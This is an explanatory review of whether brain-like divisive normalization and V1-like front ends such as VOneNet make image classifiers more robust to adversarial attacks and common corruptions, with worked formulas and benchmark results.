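# Does brain-like normalization make neural networks more robust to adversarial attack and distribution shift?

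## Background: the kinds of robustness and how each is measured

Brain-like normalization means building the gain control used in biological vision into an artificial neural network. Gain control adjusts how strongly a unit responds according to the overall strength of its input. Its best-known form, divisive normalization, divides a unit's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of units. Some researchers add only this operation to a network, while others put a fixed model of early vision, called a front end, before an ordinary trained network. Both groups hope to reduce the errors caused by adversarial attacks, fog, noise and unfamiliar kinds of picture.

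The hope that brain-like normalization will make networks more robust rests partly on how widespread gain control is in the nervous system. According to *Stimulus Contrast and Retinogeniculate Signal Processing*, the gain of neurons in the retina, the thalamus and the primary visual cortex (V1) falls as image contrast rises, so their responses level off before contrast reaches 100%. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) treats divisive normalization as a "canonical" computation that cortical areas repeat in vision, hearing, smell, attention and decision-making.

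People used to be much better than networks at recognising objects in distorted images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three well-known networks on images with twelve kinds of distortion, showing people each image for 200 milliseconds. People and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes. People did better on everything else, slightly at low contrast and by more under noise, blur and rotation. Training a network on distorted images helped only with the kind of distortion it was trained on. A network that learned to recognise objects under salt-and-pepper noise fell to chance under uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

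That gap has since largely closed, though not by copying the cortex. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models beat people on most sets, and larger training sets had the biggest single effect. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. One of them, a checkerboard of light and dark patches, tests adaptation to local lighting, which is close to what gain control is for. The best model beat the best human observer on it by a wide margin. Current models still have weak spots. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that mild glass blur lowers the accuracy of models that handle both images and text by about 8 points on average, and that resampling and geometric distortions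 lower it by up to 34.

So human superiority is a weaker argument for brain-like design than it was in 2018. However, none of these human comparisons tested adversarial attacks, which are a different problem.

### Worst case and average case

Adversarial robustness is performance in the worst case. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and the perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacker's problem as a maximisation, solved separately for each image:

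$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The network has parameters $\theta$, and its loss $L$ grows as its answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ within the budget. The attacker looks for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the loss. The defender faces a min-max problem because it must choose $\theta$ to minimize this maximum loss, averaged over $\mathcal{D}$.

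Practical attacks only approximate that maximum, so robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case perturbation. The bound can be very loose, especially under gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

Corruption robustness is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

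$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is a corruption, such as blur or fog, drawn from a set $C$ without regard to the model. Robustness to domain shift is also an average, but over a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ instead of $\mathcal{D}$. For example, $\mathcal{D}'$ might contain sketches instead of photographs, with the same categories. A tester can estimate either average by measuring accuracy on a large enough random sample, but can't estimate a worst case this way, however large the sample.

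A model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial change. If a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its $d$ pixel values, with weights $w$, an attacker who may move the image a distance $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ by moving it along $w$. Random noise of the same length points mostly in directions that don't affect the score, so it typically shifts the score by only about $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072, so the attacker's shift is about 55 times larger.

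Gains in adversarial robustness can also fail to carry over to distribution shift. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns, improves accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur. But Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report that it cuts accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast change in a standard test. Their explanation is that the image changes that fool an ordinary network are mostly fine-grained, or high in spatial frequency, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast changes disturb. This explanation is incomplete, because when they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%.

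A bird classifier may learn to rely on the background, water or land, because it usually matches the species in the training photographs. This reliance can cause errors under domain shift. Earlier work found that adversarial training can strengthen it. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show in a simplified mathematical setting that the effect can reverse when the misleading correlation is only moderate.

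### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

A budget limits the size of a change, usually measured by one of three norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets allow different attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, or about 0.03, produces a change of 0.03 in L-infinity, 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, produces a change of 1 in all three norms. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while an L2 budget of 1 allows the second but not the first. Wang and colleagues multiply the L-infinity budget by $\sqrt{d}$ to get a comparable L2 budget, which gives both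 attacks the same maximum L2 size but does not make them equivalent. Papers may write the same budget as 8/255, 0.031 or "8".

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

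$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, its designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ instead, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back inside the budget (the operation $\Pi$) whenever a step leaves it:

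$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Both attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and PGD is the standard one.

Measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They also give a good reason to distrust tests that use FGSM alone. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but its attack had failed to find changes that would fool the network. Any budget above 0.5 is enough to turn every image a uniform grey, which no classifier can get right except by luck.

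Adversarial training solves the min-max problem above directly by running PGD on each batch of training images and then updating the network on the results. This lowers clean accuracy, which in the CIFAR-10 experiment was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. It also takes more computation. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps per training example, each with its own forward and backward pass, so each round of training takes roughly eight times the work. The network also has to be large enough, since their smallest networks gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD. Replacing PGD with FGSM, which needs less computation, did not help at large budgets, because the networks overfitted to FGSM's narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

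### The test sets

Most of the work on brain-like normalization uses a few image collections. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny ImageNet lies between them, with 200 categories at 64 by 64 pixels. Experiments on the smaller sets require much less computation, but their results may not hold at ImageNet's scale.

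For corruption, the usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

ImageNet-C has matching versions for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Models are not supposed to train on the corruptions used to test them. This is easy to ensure for a network trained only on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues found images with similar blur, noise and compression throughout the web-scale collections used to train current models. A high ImageNet-C score from such a model may only show that it was trained on similar corruptions.

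### Relative gains and gains in points

Papers on this subject report improvement in two ways. A gain in points is the difference between two accuracies. A relative gain is that difference as a share of the baseline's score. The same result can look large or small depending on the choice, and a third option, the relative cut in errors, ranks results differently again:

| Baseline accuracy | New accuracy | Gain in points | Relative gain | Relative cut in errors |
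|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 100% | 2% |
| 20% | 24% | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 84% | 4 | 5% | 20% |

Relative gains are most likely to make a method look better than it is when baseline accuracy is close to zero, as it usually is for an undefended network under a strong attack. If accuracy rises from 2% to 4%, a paper can truthfully report that robustness doubled, even though the model still fails on 96 of every 100 images.

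ImageNet-C has its own relative measure, which is defined differently. Its standard score, the mean corruption error (mCE), is a network's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, then averaged across corruptions. The "Relative mCE" first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much accuracy is lost to corruption. AlexNet scores 100% on both measures, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common baseline, has an mCE of 76.7% but a Relative mCE of 105.0%, so its better score on corrupted images came from being more accurate on images in general.

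### What to ask of a claim

A method can fail at one kind of robustness and improve another, so it matters which kind a study measured. Adversarial logit pairing was designed to defend against adversarial attacks, and other researchers had already broken it when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on Tiny ImageNet images with small, non-adversarial changes. It still made the network's predictions change 41% less often, in relative terms.

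For a claim about adversarial robustness, the reader next needs to know the perturbation budget, its norm, and the attack used. Accuracy at a budget of 1/255 is weak evidence of accuracy at 8/255, and accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of accuracy under PGD.

The choice of baseline also matters. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, note that the architectures most popular in vision science are clearly less robust than people when trained only on ImageNet, while networks trained on at least 14 million images come close to human robustness. A method that improves on an ImageNet-only network might therefore show no advantage over a network trained on more data. Claims of adversarial robustness also need a comparison with an adversarially trained network at the same perturbation budget.

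The last step is to identify which component produced the robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, were unusually robust to noise and low contrast. Ordinary labelled networks trained with SimCLR's image alterations (random crops, colour changes and blur) were just as robust, so the gain came from the alterations rather than from learning without labels. Similarly, a V1-like front end can combine fixed filters, normalization and neuronal noise, which is random variation that imitates the variability of real neurons, so its robustness may not come from normalization. Testing this requires removing the normalization, retraining the network with everything else in place, and measuring robustness again.

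## Choose a normalization and work out what it does to a perturbation

Before training a network, a designer can work out on paper much of how normalization affects a small perturbation. The effect depends mostly on which units share a divisor and on the size of the constant in that divisor.

### The formula from visual cortex

In the standard model of V1 before the 1990s, a simple cell added up the light in its part of the image with fixed weights, so doubling the contrast should have doubled its response, but real responses level off. This seems to depend on the contrast of the image rather than on the cell reaching its maximum firing rate, because a cell that sees a grating at an angle it doesn't prefer fires weakly and still levels off at about the same contrast. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells inhibit one another, so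 that the activity of the whole group divides each cell's response. This also explains why a second grating, at right angles to the first, weakens a cell's response even if it has no effect on that cell when shown alone. The second grating drives other cells in the group, which raises the divisor.

The usual form of the formula is

$$R_j=\gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+\sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

Here $D_j$ is the drive of unit $j$, the non-negative input it receives before normalization, and $\gamma$ sets the largest possible response. The sum runs over the pool, the group of units that share in the division. The pool normally includes unit $j$ itself.

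The exponent $n$ controls how strongly the units compete. If two units have drives of 3 and 1, the first unit's response is 3 times the second's at $n=1$, 9 times at $n=2$ and 81 times at $n=4$. Recordings from V1 usually give an exponent between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2.

The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and sets the activity at which responses start to level off. A unit alone in its pool reaches half its maximum when its drive equals $\sigma$. Machine learning researchers have borrowed the formula more or less unchanged. *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) describes it as gain control that keeps responses within a desired range while roughly preserving their relative values.

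If two units have drives (3, 1), with $n=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the divisor is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11 and the responses are 9/11 = 0.82 and 1/11 = 0.09. At ten times the contrast, the drives are (30, 10), the divisor is 1,001, and the responses are 0.90 and 0.10. The tenfold increase in contrast raises each response by only about 10%.

The first unit's sensitivity to a small change in its own drive is the derivative

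$$\frac{\partial R_1}{\partial D_1}=\frac{2D_1(\sigma^2+D_2^2)}{(\sigma^2+D_1^2+D_2^2)^2}$$

The first unit's sensitivity to its own drive falls about sixteenfold, from 0.099 at the original contrast to 0.0060 at ten times that contrast. The table also shows a fainter input and the unit's sensitivity to its neighbour's drive, which is negative because the neighbour's drive appears only in the divisor.

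| Drives | Responses | Sensitivity of unit 1 to its own drive | Sensitivity of unit 1 to unit 2's drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.015 |
| (3, 1) | 0.82, 0.09 | 0.099 | −0.149 |
| (30, 10) | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.0060 | −0.018 |

At the two higher contrasts, the first unit is more sensitive to its neighbour's drive than to its own. An attacker would therefore weaken the unit's response more by slightly raising the neighbour's drive than by lowering the unit's own drive by the same amount.

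Most of the sixteenfold fall in sensitivity is a change of scale rather than a gain in robustness. The two units share a divisor, so the one with the larger drive always has the larger response. Suppose the next step in the network picks the stronger unit. To change the outcome, an attacker has to close the gap between the drives, which means moving each of them by 1 when they are (3, 1) and by 10 when they are (30, 10). The same attack would work without normalization, so high-contrast inputs in this example are harder to attack whether or not the network normalizes.

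Later layers usually do something more complicated than picking the stronger unit. A bounded response might help there because it limits how far one unit can push the next layer, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether it does. Very small sensitivities can also cause gradient masking.

### The pool in macaque V1

The textbook version of the formula gives every nearby cell equal weight in the pool. Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, learned the weights from recordings instead. They used the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys, which watched a rapid sequence of natural images and textures, 60 milliseconds each. The model passes the image through 32 learned filters and then divides each filter's output $y_l$ by a weighted sum over all of them:

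$$z_l=\frac{y_l^{\,n_l}}{\sigma_l^{\,n_l}+\sum_k p_{kl}\,y_k^{\,n_k}}$$

Training adjusted the filters, the weights $p_{kl}$, the constants and the exponents together, to predict how many times each neuron would fire.

In the learned pools, filters within 45 degrees of a given filter's orientation contributed 1.5 times as much to its divisor as the rest, and those closest in orientation contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. The exponents averaged 1.61, a little below the 2 used in the worked example.

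To see how much this mattered, Burg and colleagues compared four models by the share of variance they explained, leaving out the random variation between repeats of the same image:

| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Filters without normalization | 46.6% |
| Normalization with equal weights | 48.9% |
| Normalization with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

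Equal weights gave 2.3 of the 3.0 points that normalization added, so a designer who wants V1-like responses loses fairly little by using a uniform pool. The convolutional network did even better, so V1 neurons also do things this formula leaves out. These results are only about predicting neural responses, and a pool that predicts them slightly better won't necessarily make a classifier harder to fool.

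Unequal weights give each unit its own divisor instead of a shared one. The unit with the larger drive may then have the smaller response, and the smallest successful attack can be larger or smaller than it would be without normalization.

The images in this experiment mostly fitted inside the patch of the visual field that drives each neuron, so the recordings reveal little about how the area around that patch contributes to the pool. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) studies this in artificial networks. Its model includes surrounding units in the pool only where their responses are statistically dependent on those at the centre, so the pool can change from one part of an image to another.

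The formula also doesn't specify how neurons arrive at the normalized response. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, studied a circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that settles on the response the formula gives. For one version of the circuit, they proved that this settled state is stable whatever the parameters and inputs. Stable here means that the activity returns to its settled state after a small disturbance while the input stays the same, so a stable circuit can still respond very differently to a slightly different image.

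### Normalization layers as choices of pool

Most deep networks already contain some normalization, which their designers added to make training faster and more reliable. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, showed that several of these layers are close relatives of the cortical formula. In simplified notation, their template is

$$v_j=z_j-\operatorname{mean}_{A_j}(z),\qquad \tilde z_j=\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\operatorname{mean}_{B_j}(v^2)}}$$

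where $z_j$ is a unit's activation and $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the sets of activations used to compute the mean and the divisor. Different sets, together with different values of $\sigma$, produce batch, layer or divisive normalization. Compared with the cortical formula, the template subtracts a mean first, averages over the pool instead of summing, and takes a square root, so that the output is proportional to the drive and not to its square. Most layers then multiply each output by a learned scale and add a learned shift.

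AlexNet used a simpler version called local response normalization. It subtracts no mean. At each position in the image, it divides the output of each filter, or channel, by a power of the pooled activity of the channels next to it in the list:

$$b_i=\frac{a_i}{\left(k+\alpha\sum_{j\in N(i)}a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

The designers fixed $k$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the size of the neighbourhood $N(i)$ in advance.

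| Normalization | What it pools over | Subtracts a mean? | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local response (AlexNet) | neighbouring channels at one position | no | yes |
| Batch | one channel, at every position in every image of the training batch | yes | no |
| Group | a block of channels, at every position in one image | yes | in channels only |
| Layer | every unit in the layer, for one input | yes | no |
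| RMS | the same units as layer normalization | no | no |
| Divisive (Ren and colleagues) | all channels within a small window of positions | yes | in position only |

Training adjusts at most the scale and shift that follow the division, while the pool in each of these layers stays fixed. Ren and colleagues, for example, used windows of 5 by 5 positions in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network and 3 by 3 in the next two.

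In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, layer and RMS normalization act separately on the vector of $d$ activations for each token, which is a short piece of text. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write the core of layer normalization as $(\mathbf{x}-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of that one vector. RMS normalization skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

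$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\operatorname{RMS}(\mathbf{x})},\qquad \operatorname{RMS}(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Batch normalization belongs to the family only during training. Afterwards, it normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored from the training data, so its divisor no longer depends on the current image. The layer then multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. This isn't gain control, because a change in contrast passes through like any other change. Batch normalization can still affect robustness through what the network learned while training with it.

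The other big difference is the constant $\sigma$. In the cortical formula it is comparable in size to the drives, while standard batch and layer normalization include only a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Ren and colleagues added a larger constant to both, along with a penalty that encourages sparse activations, and accuracy on small-image classification consistently improved. They added the larger constant to get a steadier estimate of the variance, but it also directly affects how much the layer can amplify a perturbation.

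### What RMS normalization does to a small change

RMS normalization is the easiest member of the family to analyse. Leave out the learned scale, and write $r$ for the root mean square of $\mathbf{x}$, which equals $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert/\sqrt d$. Now add a small change $\boldsymbol\delta$ to $\mathbf{x}$. Only the part of $\boldsymbol\delta$ that points along $\mathbf{x}$ alters the vector's length to first order, so $r$ grows by about $\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta/(dr)$. Putting that into $\mathbf{x}/r$ and keeping the first-order terms gives the change in the output:

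$$\Delta\mathbf{y}\approx\frac{1}{r}\Big(\boldsymbol\delta-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta)\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

The expression in brackets is $\boldsymbol\delta$ with its component along $\mathbf{x}$ taken out. As a matrix, this is the layer's Jacobian, the table of all its sensitivities:

$$J=\frac{1}{r}\left(I-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\hat{\mathbf{x}}^\top\right)$$

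*A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) proves the same result and calls the layer a "radial filter". If $\boldsymbol\delta$ points along $\mathbf{x}$, so that every activation changes by the same percentage, the layer removes it. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{x}$, the layer only multiplies it by $1/r$.

RMS normalization moves each vector straight towards or away from the origin until it lands on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ (*Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026). A perturbation therefore changes the output only if it changes the vector's direction, not just its length. Layer normalization subtracts the mean before doing the same, so it also removes any perturbation that adds the same amount to every activation.

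For $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, the root mean square is 3.54 and the sideways gain is 1/3.54 = 0.28. For (0.3, 0.4), the gain is 2.8. The layer maps both vectors to the same output, (0.85, 1.13), which removes the tenfold difference in strength between them. But a sideways change of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.028 for the first vector and by 0.28 for the second.

So RMS normalization protects against changes in overall strength but not against other perturbations. In a layer with 4,096 activations, it blocks one direction and leaves an attacker 4,095, while layer normalization leaves 4,094. A white-box attacker loses almost nothing by avoiding the blocked directions. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured a similar proportion, although its experiment concerned training and not attacks. It counted how many independent directions of change survive passing through a deep, untrained network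 256 units wide. The projection in the RMS normalization Jacobian accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the full number, or about one direction in 256.

Even the protection against changes of strength is limited, because a real change in lighting rarely scales every activation equally. Suppose two activations come from the left half of an image and two from the right, with values (3, 4, 3, 4), and a shadow halves the right side to give (3, 4, 1.5, 2). RMS normalization over all four turns the original into (0.85, 1.13, 0.85, 1.13) and the shadowed version into (1.07, 1.43, 0.54, 0.72), so the left side becomes stronger even though the shadow didn't reach it. Lei shows that for any uneven scaling, the relative change in the output is at most the coefficient of variation of the scale factors, calculated with more weight on the stronger activations.

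Normalizing each half separately would remove the shadow completely, which is an argument for the cortex's local pools, at least against uneven lighting. Smaller pools also block more of the directions an attacker could use, one for each pool if the pools don't overlap. They do this by discarding information, because the network can no longer compare the strength of different pools. With one unit per pool, only the sign of each activation remains.

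Skip connections weaken the protection further. In most current transformers, each block normalizes a copy of its input, processes the copy and adds the result back to the unnormalized original. Suppose the original is (3, 4) and the block adds (1, 0), giving (4, 4). Doubling the original to (6, 8) leaves the normalized copy unchanged, so the block still adds (1, 0) and the total is (7, 8). The two totals point in different directions, so a later normalization turns them into different vectors, (1, 1) and (0.93, 1.06). The doubling therefore changes the network's output, even though each normalization layer would remove it by itself.

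### Faint inputs and the size of the constant

The factor $1/r$ is the more worrying part of the Jacobian, because it grows without limit as the activations shrink. When a patch of empty sky barely activates a layer, RMS normalization scales those weak activations up to full strength, along with any noise or adversarial change in them.

Whether this does harm depends on the rest of the network. The layer does not increase the relative size of a sideways change. A change of 0.1 is 20% of the length of (0.3, 0.4), and after normalization it is still 20% of the length of the output. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that layer normalization makes no difference to a network if every layer's output scales in proportion to its input and the final answer ignores overall scale. One example is a network of linear filters and rectifiers, without added constants, that picks the highest-scoring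 category. RMS normalization can neither protect nor harm such a network. It does harm where the network would otherwise have ignored faint activations, for example because they fell below a threshold.

Very small activations do occur in real models. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes a method for adapting language models that passes signals through the RMS normalization Jacobian. Some tokens had an unusually low root mean square $r$, including the beginning-of-text token at certain layers of the open model OLMo-2. On these tokens, the factor $1/r$ was large enough to destabilize adaptation, so the method uses a minimum $r$ of 0.5 in this calculation. This instability arose without an attack, but the same factor would multiply a perturbation to those activations. The learned scale also affects the size of the perturbation because it multiplies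 the result of the division. In the OLMo-2 layers that the method adapted, one set of normalization layers had scales between 0.25 and 0.39, which reduced the change to about a third of its size.

Adding a constant inside the square root puts a ceiling on the gain. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) uses the small constant $\epsilon$ of RMS normalization to bound its Jacobian. With $r=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}$, the gain can never exceed $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. That is a weak guarantee when $\epsilon$ is tiny, since a value of one millionth still allows a gain of 1,000. A constant the size of $\sigma$ in the cortical formula is much more effective:

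| Input | Output, no constant | Sideways gain | Output, constant of 1 | Sideways gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.28 | (0.82, 1.09) | 0.27 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 2.8 | (0.28, 0.38) | 0.94 |

The constant brings the gain for the faint input below 1 and hardly changes the gain for the strong one. But the layer's output now depends on contrast, and the faint input produces an output about a third as large. No constant avoids this tradeoff, because a layer that gives a faint input the same output as a strong one has to multiply the faint input by more, and it multiplies the perturbation by the same factor.

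Gains also multiply across layers. If each of ten layers doubled the distance between two nearly identical inputs, the last would leave them 1,024 times as far apart. According to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), normalization can cause such exponential growth, which may partly explain why batch normalization affects adversarial robustness. However, Everett found that in untrained transformer-style networks, the activations on the skip path grow roughly with the square root of depth. The gain of the normalization layers therefore shrinks with depth, to about a tenth of its initial value after a hundred blocks.

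A designer can check for this problem without running an attack by recording the root mean square at the input of every normalization layer over a set of clean images, then dividing the learned scales by the smallest values. Where the result is large, a small perturbation could grow, and a larger constant would limit it.

### Learned pools and clean accuracy

A learned pool can improve ordinary accuracy. Miller et al. (2022, *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*) arranged the features of each layer in a line and let each one divide its neighbours, with an influence that fell off exponentially with distance. The network learned the parameters of this division. They added it to versions of AlexNet with batch normalization, with group normalization and with no other normalization. Accuracy rose in all three, generally by 1 to 2 points, on both ImageNet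 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. They do not claim the same consistent gain for networks with layer normalization. Veerabadran et al. (2021, *Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs*) added a different learnable divisive layer to a nine-layer network and also improved its accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet.

These gains are in accuracy on clean images, which can move in the opposite direction from robustness, as it does under adversarial training. One result from Miller et al. weakly suggests that divisive normalization could reduce robustness. Used alone, it made the first layer's filters respond more to short wavelengths, which carry fine detail, and Yin and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary networks work mostly through fine detail. This evidence is weak because the shape of the first layer's filters doesn't determine how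 the whole network behaves under attack. When Miller et al. combined divisive normalization with batch or group normalization, the increase came at middle wavelengths instead.

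## Build a V1-like front end and find which part does the work

Normalization is only one feature of V1, and the best-known V1-like network, VOneNet, doesn't include it. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNet, which replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. This made networks much harder to fool with very small adversarial changes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues also removed the model's parts one at a time, so we can trace most of the gain to particular parts.

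### From pixels to noisy responses

The front end starts with 512 channels of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds most strongly where the image contains similar stripes. Up to a constant factor, its weight at each point is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2s_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2s_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\phi)$$

Here $x$ runs across the stripes and $y$ along them, $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, $\phi$ is their position within the patch, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ set the patch's size and shape. Each filter has a random orientation, frequency, size and shape, drawn from distributions measured in primate V1. Each filter takes input from only one colour channel and stays fixed during training.

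Half of the channels imitate V1's simple cells, and the other half imitate its complex cells. A simple cell keeps positive filter outputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A complex cell combines the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. As a grating slides past, one filter's output follows a cosine and the other's follows a sine. Their squares add to a constant, so the complex cell's response doesn't depend on where the grating's stripes fall.

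The next step adds neuronal noise. A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time it sees the same image, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. The front end imitates this by adding independent Gaussian noise to each response $z$, which Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write as

$$\tilde z=z+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal N\big(0,\,|az+b|\big)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ convert a response into the number of spikes a V1 neuron would fire in 25 milliseconds. That number averages 0.324 when there is an image and 0.073 when there isn't. For a unit at 0.324 spikes, the standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{0.324}=0.57$, so the noise is typically larger than the response. For a unit ten times as active, the standard deviation is about half the response. The noise stays on during both training and use.

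A trained 1×1 convolution then reduces the 512 channels to the number that the next block takes as input. It computes weighted sums of the channels separately at each of the 56 by 56 positions. The rest of the network is standard and is trained in the standard way.

The VOneNet front end does not include divisive normalization. Doubling the input doubles a simple cell's response before noise is added, as in the model of V1 that Heeger set out to correct. The block that the front end replaces usually includes a normalization layer, so a VOneNet may contain less normalization than the network it came from. Dapello and colleagues named divisive normalization as a possible extension. Later versions add it or a model of the stages before the cortex, as in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024). The original VOneNet results are therefore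 evidence about filters and noise, not normalization.

### Results on ImageNet

The front end improved accuracy under attack in all three networks that Dapello and colleagues tried: ResNet50, AlexNet and CORnet-S. They compared the ResNet50 version, VOneResNet50, with two ResNet50s that were defended through training. One was adversarially trained, and the other was trained on images with added noise patterns and altered textures to defend against common corruptions.

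| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet50 trained on noise and altered textures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

VOneResNet50 was almost as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network, lost much less accuracy on clean images, and needed no adversarial examples in training. It was only 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Dapello and colleagues also report the mean of white-box and corruption accuracy. VOneResNet50 beat the ordinary network by 18 points on this measure, almost entirely because it was more accurate under attack.

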